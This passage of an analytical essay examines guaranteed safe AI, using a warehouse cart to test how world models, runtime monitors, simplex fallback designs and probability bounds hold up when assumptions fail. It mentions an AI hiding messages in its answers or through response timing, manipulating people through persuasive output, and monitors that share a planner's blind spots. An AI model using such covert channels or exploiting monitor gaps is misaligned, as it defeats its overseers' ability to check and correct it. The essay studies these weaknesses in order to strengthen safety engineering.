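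The engineers then doubled the pressure controller's gain in the control software. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the next recorded stop, the measurements left the range that the old model allowed. Widening the ranges fixed this. Before they recorded the changed system, though, the engineers could only have added a margin based on judgement, which has no statistical guarantee.

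For the recorded conditions, Lützow and colleagues can state how far such a model is likely to generalise. On average, the probability that it covers a new recording is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

where p is the number of ranges fitted and n is the number of recordings. With six ranges and six recordings, this is 1 − 6/7, or only about 14%, and they accept that a useful guarantee would need considerably more data. To guarantee 95%, they would need 119 recordings. To bring the probability of a surprise down to one in a million, they would need about six million.

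In Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff's simulated pendulum example, 500 recordings are enough to show at least 95% coverage with near certainty, but showing 98% takes about 1,160. They write that exact conformance "cannot be certified from finite data". So statistics can support a claim that the model is usually right, but for very low failure rates engineers also need physical reasons or wide margins.

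The formula also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means it could equally have been one of them. All eight brake tests used the same pressure command, so they provide no guarantee for a driver who brakes gently. Testers rely on much the same assumption, and it is particularly doubtful for an AI planner that searches for unusual situations.

Testing the braking model still supports proofs about every planner that might drive the cart, whereas testing the cart directly shows only how one planner behaved. Engineers can also gather the evidence one component at a time. Lützow and colleagues prove that if the models of two components are sound in this sense, so is the model that connects them. With ten components that each come in three versions, engineers would need 30 analyses instead of one for each of the 59,049 combinations. The combined model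 usually allows more than one fitted to the whole system would, so large models built this way may allow so much that they prove little.

### Grounding the model in physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they rank specifications, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column apply their scale to the cart.

| Level | Kind of world model | For the cart |
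|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A planner trained on past journeys |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A neural network that predicts how the cart will move |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models they already trust | AI proposes many models of braking, and engineers check that it takes the standard formula seriously |
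| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Engineers read every assumption about brakes, floors and people |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A braking model derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | "Never send a command for more than 2 m/s" |

Level 5 is the extreme case of overapproximation. The result holds in any warehouse because it covers only the commands the software sends, not whether the cart obeys them. A single system can mix levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using stronger models for sensors than for people.

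Level 4 has caused the most argument, because it offers a way to prove soundness instead of assuming it. An engineer would replace f with the laws of physics and prove that the model allows everything those laws allow. Dalrymple and colleagues call this very ambitious, but they think current theories are accurate enough in the relevant conditions and that the specification could forbid the system to leave those conditions. They expect the main obstacle to be the enormous amount of computation, which they propose to reduce by building the models in layers, as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the approach is appealing because no AI can break the laws of physics, however clever it is.

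Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. In the discussion of Dickson's article, Omohundro replied that physics does have one for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. The exceptions are places such as the surroundings of black holes, and particle energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, far more than the less than 10 electronvolts involved in a chemical bond.

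One commenter pointed out that cosmic rays reaching the Earth can exceed this limit. Omohundro agreed, saying the most extreme case exceeds it by a factor of more than a billion, but said an adversary would find such particles extremely hard to make. His point seems sound, since nobody has suggested how a warehouse robot could cause harm through unknown particle physics.

The same commenter's better objection was that nobody has ever worked out from quantum field theory how water freezes. Engineers move from one level of description to the next by using measurements and approximations suited to a particular problem, and they overbuild their machines to suppress effects they can't calculate. Another participant argued that scientists generally know what each approximation leaves out and could do a more accurate calculation if they needed one. As evidence of the field's honesty, this participant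 said that for decades everyone knew the standard way to calculate a semiconductor's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, gave answers that were too small.

Scientists can work with a known bias if they can allow for it, but a proof requires someone to establish the largest possible error at every step from the physics of particles to the behaviour of brakes. The defender of physics in this exchange said they probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

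Omohundro also argued that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. A weight on a spring keeps a constant total energy E, equal to ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x its distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so one line of algebra shows that x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. Another commenter doubted that anyone would find such shortcuts for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro accepted that their behaviour is likely to be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that it stays within certain constraints.

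The debate about whether physics is complete matters little for the cart, because the oil, the pedestrian and the box all obeyed the known laws. Mechanics relates braking to friction, but doesn't determine whether somebody has spilled oil in the south aisle this morning. A Level 4 model would replace the assumption that the braking formula is right, which few people doubt, and leave the assumptions about the floor unchanged. Physics can help more with absolute limits, such as how much energy a battery can release, since these hold whatever state the warehouse is in.

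### Open domains and human minds

Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being vacuous. He complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when asked whether their method is feasible, but talk about the dangers of near-future AI when asked why it matters. He wanted to see a demonstration instead of more papers. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

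His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives biology as an example. He says that proving synthesised DNA is safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He mentions recently discovered RNA in the human gut that forms tiny structures whose purpose nobody knows. A model of the body written a few years earlier could not have had a variable for these structures, and no amount of caution about the other variables would have made up for the omission.

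Omohundro replied that under his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and a machine would make only those. The system would not have to work out which sequences are safe. Treating every unapproved sequence as dangerous overapproximates the danger and requires no model of the body. But it leaves the difficult biological judgement to the board, and researchers could not make anything new until the board had approved it.

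More generally, Omohundro pointed out that engineers design systems to be predictable. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that strongly guarantee their chips behave as intended. Designing a warehouse this way might mean fencing off the aisles so that the model can safely omit pedestrians. Restricting the environment is often better than widening the model, but it is possible only where somebody controls the environment.

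Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they say that if an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough for people to build a sufficiently accurate model. This doesn't quite follow. An AI carrying out a plan needs to predict whether it will reach its goal, but a safety guarantee also has to cover the plan's other effects. The cart's planner could get the cart to the loading bay every time even if nobody could predict what happens to loose boxes. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't read or check.

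Another critic, discussing the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, considered a related plan of Dalrymple's in which people would use a form of imprecise probability to build, by hand, an interpretable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does. The critic thought this "very likely to be totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor", but still a reasonable direction for a very ambitious project, and thought a weaker version might have some value.

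Ammann had written that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be dangerous to talk to, because they might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it.

The cart's safety proof needs no psychology, because a pedestrian can affect whether the cart stops in time only by moving, and people can move only so fast. The modeller can therefore leave the pedestrian's thoughts and intentions unspecified. This approach is harder to apply to a persuasive chatbot, because the harm depends on what the person comes to believe. A model in which anyone who reads a message may come to believe anything and act on it would be sound, but it could not be used to prove any message safe.

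Ammann doesn't seem to have answered the commenter directly, but her reply to critics concedes much of the point. She considers the approach best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic. She thinks it less suitable where the outcome depends on individual behavior, unless people's differences average out across a large group. She doesn't consider it a promising way to make safe chatbots, and her examples of better uses include electricity grids and supply chains.

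She does propose a way to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers. The verifier would check that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit, the information in a yes or no. Where this is too strict, the verifier could instead limit how much information the choice conveys. For example, if 1,024 routes through the warehouse are acceptable, a planner that picks one can convey up to 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

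Another commenter used this idea to answer the question about psychology. The proposal is to assume that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits, and to let people use the AI at most N times. This is an overapproximation because it limits only the total amount of information and leaves open how a person might react to any particular message. The commenter also warned that the AI could convey extra information by answering some questions faster than others, that a thousand hostile bits in one minute may be more dangerous than the same number over a year, and that nobody knows a safe value for N.

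The limit would also have to be very tight, because even a thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, enough for a short but possibly harmful message. A system under such a tight limit could still check proofs or choose delivery routes, but it couldn't explain its choices or hold a conversation.

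## Checking the world model while the system runs

A world model may leave out something that happens, however much it allows for. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI therefore have a second reply to the inheritance objection, which is to keep comparing the model with the world after deployment and to stop relying on the guarantee when the two don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup if there are any. Ammann suggests the same for the table-tennis robot, since a computer could detect during a game that the ball wasn't bouncing as predicted.

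The component that makes the comparison is a *runtime monitor*. The backup is a *fallback controller*, which is simpler than the main one and which engineers have better reason to trust. For the warehouse cart, the process has four steps:

1. The monitor computes a prediction from the model. If the cart brakes from 2 m/s at 4 m/s² or more, its speed after 0.1 s of braking is at most 1.6 m/s.
2. A sensor measures the actual speed. On the oily floor, where the cart brakes at only 1.5 m/s², it is 1.85 m/s.
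3. The monitor compares the two. Since 1.85 is more than 1.6, the assumption about braking is false on this floor and the theorem doesn't apply.
4. The fallback controller takes over and limits the cart to 1.3 m/s. At that speed it stops within 0.7 m even on the oil, so the existing sensor is good enough again.

The monitor works even if nobody has thought of oil, and worn brake pads or a wet floor would trigger the same alarm. It can therefore reveal some of the omissions that, according to the objection, nobody can list in advance.

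### The simplex design

Control engineers have paired capable but unproven controllers with simple, reliable ones since the 1990s. In this *simplex architecture*, the advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module can hand control to the simple one as a fallback. The module has to switch early, because a cart moving at 2 m/s towards a shelf a few centimetres away will hit it whichever controller is in charge. Engineers therefore work out the *recoverable states*, from which the fallback can still bring the machine to safety, and the module switches before the machine leaves them.

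The original design requires a proof that the fallback controller is safe, which can be hard to get for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In this version, the advanced controller proposes one command at a time, and the fallback controller extends it into a plan ending in a situation that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The decision module then checks the plan against the world model. If the plan passes, the machine carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. If it fails, the machine carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

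Suppose a cart with a better sensor detects a shelf 1 m ahead, and its planner proposes to continue at 2 m/s for another 0.1 s. The cart would travel 0.2 m in that time and another 0.7 m while stopping, so the plan needs 0.9 m and passes. After that step, the shelf is 0.8 m away and the planner proposes the same again. This plan also needs 0.9 m, so it fails. The cart follows the stored plan instead, braking and stopping 0.1 m short of the shelf.

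The safety proof is a short induction. The module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, whatever the two controllers propose. This is attractive for AI because nobody has to predict the advanced controller's long-term behavior. Ammann points out that the verifier needs to show only that the next couple of steps keep the system within recoverable states. But the backup plan must stay safe forever, which is easiest if it ends with the machine at rest.

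A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem, but the guarantee would be vacuous. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the module never interferes if the advanced controller's commands always lead to recoverable states and the other two components always find and accept a safe plan when one exists.

In tests of the design, simulated F-16s flew towards each other from around a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen.

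These results show that the design can cope with bad controllers, but not with a bad world model, because the module checked plans for the aircraft using the same equations that the simulation used to move them. Mehmood and colleagues say their checks assume an accurate model, which they don't consider overly burdensome because conventional control theory assumes it too. But the inheritance objection is about this assumption. On an oily floor, the module would approve the same plan for the cart, which would start braking 0.8 m from the shelf and hit it at about 1.5 m/s. The module can allow for errors by checking a range of outcomes, as Mehmood and colleagues did for a group of simulated robots in about 2 milliseconds per check, but the guarantee then depends on the range being wide enough.

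### Monitors derived from the proof

A monitor meant to catch a bad model has to test the model itself, and an engineer who chooses the tests by hand may miss one. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use a theorem prover to derive the tests from the verified model. Like the critics, they start from the premise that the proof applies if the real system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off".

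The main example is a water tank that holds at most m litres and currently contains x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and chooses a flow f, from draining 1 litre per second to adding 1. The flow may not exceed (m − x)/ε, so that the tank can't overflow before the next measurement.

The obvious thing to monitor is whether the level is above m, but by then the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead produces a test of whether the model can explain the change from one measurement to the next. For the tank, this comes down to a few lines of arithmetic. The flow must have obeyed the rule, no more than ε seconds may have passed, neither level may be negative, and

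new level = old level + flow × time.

The theorem prover also proves that if the test passes, the safety proof covers the new state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, says the new state "inherits the safety proof". This makes the bridging assumption much weaker, because engineers check whether the model fitted the world over the last couple of seconds instead of claiming that it always will. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that these monitors check compliance with the whole model, while a simplex module checks only control decisions.

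In a simulation with a 1-litre tank and a measurement every 2 seconds, Mitsch and Platzer introduced two faults. At 4 seconds the controller chose too large an inflow, and a monitor rejected the command before it took effect. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance that the model didn't allow for added 0.05 litres per second to the tank. The monitor detected this at 14 seconds, after an extra 0.1 litres had accumulated. Mitsch and Platzer note that the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

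The monitor might also react too late. The rule allows the controller to fill the tank exactly to the brim by the next measurement, so any extra inflow before then would make it overflow. To prevent this, Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each action whether the next state would be safe even if the world deviated from the model by some maximum amount. If the unexpected inflow is at most δ, the limit on f falls to (m − x)/ε − δ. With δ = 0.05 litres per second and measurements every 2 seconds, this leaves room for the 0.1 litres that could unexpectedly flow in between measurements.

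The guarantee now depends on δ, a bridging assumption that the monitor can't establish. Mitsch and Platzer say that no controller can ensure safety if the world can deviate from the model without limit between measurements. By assuming δ, the engineer is in effect widening the model again.

Prediction monitors also have the least evidence behind them. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors of control decisions for the tank and for four models of cars, trains and robots, but generated a prediction monitor only for the tank.

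### Learning when the model is wrong

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined such monitors with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their program controls a simulated car that must follow another without hitting or losing it. While the model matches what the monitor observes, the program may choose only actions verified by the proof. Once the monitor detects a mismatch, the program may try any action, since the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the verified ones.

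The table shows what the learned controllers did from 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps. In the runs with errors, the simulation had a 5% chance of moving the cars slightly closer together, which the model didn't allow for.

| | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with monitor | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
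| Errors, with monitor | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Errors, ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored car never crashed when the model was accurate, as the theorem guarantees. It rarely crashed even when the model was slightly wrong, a case no theorem covers. But it avoided crashes mostly by falling behind, which it did from 96% of the starting positions, so it worked poorly as cruise control. When Fulton and Platzer made the error larger, raising the perturbation from 5% to 50%, the number of crashes in a comparable test rose from 3 to 41. Rewarding the program for returning to situations that the model describes reduced this to 34.

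Fulton and Platzer's next method, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts with several candidate world models, each with its own safety proof. The program takes only actions that are safe according to every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate when an observation contradicts it. Fewer candidates mean fewer restrictions, so one version of the program looks for safe actions that will rule some out. In 1,000 simulated driving episodes in which the car's response to the controls was uncertain, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the earlier one.

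The cart's brakes might decelerate it at 4 m/s² in one candidate model and at 1.5 m/s² in another. The cart starts at 1.3 m/s, which is safe in both cases. If it then brakes hard as a test and the measured deceleration is 4 m/s², the system can drop the second model and let the cart go up to 2 m/s.

This works only if one of the candidates is accurate. If the floor is dry where the cart tests its brakes but oily five metres further on, neither candidate is accurate, and the cart speeds up towards the oil. A set of candidates amounts to one bigger world model, which leaves out anything that no candidate describes.

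The method does avoid giving the planner a reason to skip tests that could reveal hazards, an advantage that Fulton and Platzer don't dwell on. If the cart assumes a dry floor until the monitor finds otherwise, a planner that optimises for speed does better by never braking hard, because hard braking could reveal oil and lower its speed limit. If the cart has to assume oil until it has shown that the floor is dry, the same planner does better by testing the brakes, although this wastes a little time in each aisle.

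### Short deployments

Making the guarantee expire also limits reliance on an outdated model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it must shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

Wide models are more useful when the proof covers a short period. A pedestrian who walks at up to 1 m/s could be anywhere within 60 m after a minute, so proving safety for the next minute would require forbidding the cart nearly all movement. In the 0.6 s the cart needs to stop, the same pedestrian can walk at most 0.6 m.

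Frequent re-verification also lets engineers update the model with new measurements. If they test the floor every eight hours, a spill at a random time goes unnoticed for four hours on average. Hourly tests reduce this to half an hour. Repeating the proof without new measurements would not help, because the cart would pass every time, even on the oily floor.

Ammann points out that a shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to find the next one, and that the right balance depends on the application. The system also needs a safe way to stop whenever a proof isn't ready in time, since, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the controller of a moving car can't simply be switched off.

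Some problems build up over many periods. Suppose each hour's plan runs the cart's battery down slightly, until the cart stops in front of a fire exit and can't move. A check that the cart stays in states it can recover from would prevent this, but only if the model includes the battery.

### When the alarm comes too late

Monitoring closes a gap in the world model only if the deviation affects something the monitor measures, the monitor detects it while the system can still recover, and the fallback controller's own assumptions are true.

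The monitor's alarm can come too late to help the cart. Suppose the cart hasn't braked hard all morning, and its first hard stop on oil is in front of a shelf. The monitor correctly raises the alarm 0.1 s into braking, when the cart is 0.31 m from the shelf, moving at 1.85 m/s, and needs another 1.14 m to stop. The fallback controller can only keep braking, which the cart was already doing, so the cart hits the shelf at 1.58 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor.

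The limit of 1.3 m/s would have prevented the collision had it been in force earlier. At 2 m/s on this floor, the cart needs 1.53 m to stop, so it was already too close to stop in time about 0.4 s before the sensor detected the shelf. A routine stop at a loading bay that morning would have revealed the oil in time. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to imperfect sensors, contains a similar qualification. Its monitors detect a violation of the model at the earliest possible moment, and the system would have been able to recover if the fallback had intervened when the violation started.

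Some actions leave no recoverable state. If a DNA synthesiser ships a dangerous sequence or an AI system publishes somebody's medical records, later observations may show that the world model was wrong, but no fallback controller can undo the harm. The verifier has to assess such actions correctly beforehand, without help from the monitor. Engineers can sometimes add a delay, such as holding a DNA order for a day before shipping it, but that helps only if something happens during the delay that could reveal the mistake.

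Other harms never affect what the monitor measures. When the loose box slides off the cart and hits somebody, the cart still brakes as predicted, so the monitor detects no problem. It would detect a heavy load that weakened the brakes. Like a wide model, a monitor can handle omitted causes of what the model describes, but not omitted effects. It would also miss false beliefs that a chatbot leaves people with, unless somebody measures what they believe.

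The fallback controller can fail too. At 1.3 m/s, the cart stops within 0.7 m only if it can brake at about 1.5 m/s². If the floor allows just 0.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.82 m. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose backup system has a more limited specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings, possibly with several levels of backup. The cart's last level might be to stop and call for help, which assumes only that a stationary cart is harmless. That assumption is false if the cart stops in front of a fire exit. In the F-16 study, the first backup plan was to fly in circles forever, which counted as permanently safe because the model had no variable for fuel.

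### When the monitor has the same fault

The cart's monitor has to measure the cart's speed over the floor. It can do this cheaply by counting how fast the wheels turn, and the brakes may already have a sensor for that. But if the wheels lock on the oil, the sensor reads zero while the cart keeps sliding. The monitor then records a very quick stop and raises no alarm when one is most needed. A camera pointed at the floor would detect the slide.

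Learned world models create more opportunities for such shared faults. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that systems which use one model for both acting and evaluating can fail at both together, because the two functions share data and internal representations. They also note that a model's evaluation of another system is weaker evidence if the two aren't sufficiently independent. If an AI planner and its monitor both learned from videos of dry warehouses, the monitor may be wrong about the floor in exactly the cases where the planner is.

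Reliability engineers have a precise result on how much a second, simpler component can help. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two components, A and B, either of which can bring it to a safe state. A is complex and presumably has faults. B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may well be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in use. The probability that the whole system fails on a given occasion is then at most

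P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

For the cart, A could be the AI planner, which normally steers around obstacles, and B could be the simple braking rule. If the planner fails once in 1,000 occasions and there is a 1% chance that the braking rule is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

The formula uses the probability that B has any fault, instead of how often B fails, because engineers can't assume that two components fail independently (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*). An obstacle that is hard for one to detect is probably hard for the other. Two ordinary components that each fail once in 1,000 occasions might therefore fail together once in 1,000, and not once in a million as multiplication would suggest. But whether B has a fault is settled when it is built, so a difficult obstacle that makes A more likely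 to fail doesn't change the probability that B is faulty. The system fails only if A fails and B has a fault, and the probabilities of these two events can be multiplied.

This calculation requires the two probabilities to be known. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes the product as a bound at the "aleatory" level, which covers chance in the world but not the engineers' uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose one team built both components and is equally likely to have been careful or careless. If it was careful, the probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.005, and if it was careless, they are 0.0015 and 0.015. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000125, a quarter more than the product of the averages.

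A shared assumption can weaken the bound far more than this. If the planner and the braking rule both rely on a dry floor, and the floor is sometimes oily, then the braking rule is certainly imperfect. The second factor becomes 1 and the bound returns to 0.001, a hundred times higher. A proof that the braking rule meets its specification doesn't prevent this, because *perfect* here means that it never fails in the real warehouse. The inheritance objection therefore still applies to Littlewood and Rushby's result, but the result does show that a proof is most valuable for the braking rule. People can realistically check every assumption behind that rule, which they couldn't do for the planner.

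The bound also covers only failures to intervene. A fallback controller that intervenes when it shouldn't can cause an accident, for example by stopping a car on a motorway.

### What monitoring concedes

The cart's theorem rules out a collision only if the brakes provide at least 4 m/s², so it makes sense to believe the theorem and still measure the brakes. Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. Dalrymple and colleagues present monitoring as part of "defence in depth", the engineering practice of using several layers of protection in case one fails.

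The 2024 definition requires the world model to include every relevant effect, but proponents who recommend monitoring the model for errors are admitting that they aren't certain it does. Any failure rate they quote should therefore include the chance that the model is wrong and the monitor misses the error. Someone who calculates a rate of one in a million from the model alone, then presents the monitor as extra protection, is overstating the guarantee.

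A critic could go further and ask what the proof is for if the monitor and the fallback controller keep the system safe, since in the simplex design nobody proves anything about the advanced controller. Part of the answer is that the proof determines what the monitor should check. An anomaly detector trained on the cart's past stops would probably flag braking at 6 m/s², which is unusual but can't cause a collision with a shelf. It might not flag 3.9 m/s², which is ordinary but breaks the proof's assumption. A monitor derived from the model classifies both correctly. But an anomaly detector with a camera might detect a box flying off the cart, which the model can't represent. It seems best to use both kinds of monitor, and Hatfield-Dodds might well agree, since he wants formal verification in the portfolio of safety methods.

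The disagreement matters more for systems that can't recover from a mistake. A cart can usually stop and wait for help, so a flawed model with a good monitor may be safe enough. With a DNA synthesiser or a persuasive chatbot, harm may be the first sign that the model was wrong. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on the world model, in the domains where Hatfield-Dodds and other critics have the most reason to doubt such a model.

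## How much a guarantee is worth when its assumptions may be false

If a guarantee depends almost entirely on its world model, people who rely on it need to know how likely the model is to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and want world models to include uncertainty about their own accuracy, so that a less certain model yields a weaker guarantee. In a footnote, they show how a single number could express that uncertainty.

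### Errors that build up over time

Suppose an engineer proves that a system stays safe for n steps in the model. The engineer also has reason to believe that the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has held so far. Then it holds at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it does, it holds at the second with probability at least 1 − ε again, so it holds at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Continuing in this way, it holds for all n steps with probability at least

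(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof applies as long as the model holds, so the system is safe for all n steps with at least this probability.

With ε = 0.0001, the result is about 0.905 for 1,000 steps and 0.37 for 10,000. If each step is one stop by the warehouse cart, at 200 stops a day, the guarantee falls to about 90% after 5 days and 37% after 50 days. A 99% guarantee over 10,000 stops would require an ε of about one in a million.

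These figures are lower limits, because the calculation counts every failure of the model as an accident, even a harmless skid.

The calculation doesn't require failures to be independent, but it does assume that every step adds new risk. That suits spills and worn brake pads, which can appear on any day, better than it suits lasting flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the modeller made a mistake that would show up at the first stop, and the model is otherwise perfect. The probability that the cart is safe is then at least 99%, whether it makes one stop or 10,000.

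### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied lasting flaws of this kind in safety reports about particle accelerators. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that is its probability if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is

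P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

For a guaranteed safe AI system, P(X | A) is the bound the verifier computes. Suppose the bound is 10⁻⁹, there is a 0.001 chance that the model is wrong, and a wrong model leads to harm with probability 0.1. The total probability of harm is then about 10⁻⁴, a hundred thousand times the proved bound. The table shows how the total changes when one of these numbers changes.

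| Proved bound | Chance that the model is wrong | Chance of harm if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely changes the overall chance of harm, while better evidence for the model reduces it in direct proportion. A runtime monitor also reduces it proportionally, by making harm less likely when the model is wrong. The last row is Ord and colleagues' example.

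Ord and colleagues say that when the calculated risk is already tiny, an error in the argument can hardly mean that the true risk is lower, since practically any other value would be higher. This is their reply to the possible objection that an error could just as well mean a lower risk.

The proof can still be worth having. If the same system without a proof had a 1% chance of causing harm, a total of 10⁻⁴ would be a hundredfold improvement, though not the ten-millionfold improvement you would expect from the figure of 10⁻⁹.

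Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. Calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results. One argument that an accelerator would not turn the Earth into "strange matter" had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far greater than the calculated risk of at most two in a billion per year.

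A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors, which gives it a clear advantage over an ordinary safety calculation, but it doesn't correct errors in the theory or the model. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but even with perfect arithmetic they would have made the same wrong prediction, because their model left out the effect of lithium-7, the ingredient that supplied most of the energy.

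Ord and colleagues also warn that it is "not enough to make conservative estimates", which use the most extreme values compatible with the data. The warning applies to world models that deliberately allow more than can happen. Widening the range of every known variable would not have added lithium-7 to the calculation.

They put more hope in independent arguments. Physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any such holes would evaporate at once. Their next argument was that if this was wrong, the holes could not lose their electric charge either. Those that cosmic rays produce would then be just as dangerous, yet the Earth has survived them. If that was wrong too, fast-growing black holes would have swallowed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one argument does not invalidate the others. Engineers could similarly ask separate teams to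 build different world models and require a proof in each, though the teams might all overlook the same thing, just as two components of one system might fail together.

### Where the numbers could come from

All of this depends on an estimate of how likely the model is to fail, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain in their footnote how to get one. Testing can establish only fairly high rates. To be 95% confident that ε is below 0.0001, engineers would have to observe about 30,000 steps without a single failure of the model. Even then, the bound for the next 10,000 steps would be 0.37. A less cautious calculation, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before the tests, gives 0.75. Both calculations assume that deployment will resemble the tests.

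Track records are another possible source of estimates. Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often careful arguments turn out to be badly wrong. The raw retraction rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that it would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Applying these rates to models of warehouses or power grids is a stretch, but 0.001 doesn't seem an especially pessimistic guess for the chance that such a model is badly wrong.

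Estimating the chance of harm if the model is wrong is even harder, because it requires predicting what happens in situations the modeller failed to describe. Ord and colleagues say that for the collider, few people would claim to have much idea what that chance is.

Some researchers therefore want systems to learn from data, keep many models that fit it, and act cautiously when those models disagree. This would avoid relying on one model and a guess about its reliability. Dalrymple and colleagues note that machine-learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. In theory, *Bayesian induction* solves this problem. It gives each candidate model a starting probability, called its *prior*, then raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicts the data. The updated probability is called the *posterior*. Calculating posteriors exactly is usually far too slow to be practical.

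### Listening to the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider how to estimate the danger of an action when several theories fit the data and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If we average the theories' estimates, the others may outweigh the correct one. If we use the highest estimate, we can't underestimate the danger, but a single implausible theory could block any action. Their solution is to use the highest estimate among theories that are plausible enough.

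For the cart, the committee might look like this:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a collision at the next stop |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| The floor is oily in places | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| The brakes are failing | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average chance of a collision is about 0.007. The simpler of the two main rules that Bengio and colleagues propose multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted chance of harm, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Here that theory has a posterior of 0.01 and predicts a 0.5 chance of a collision, so the estimate is 0.5.

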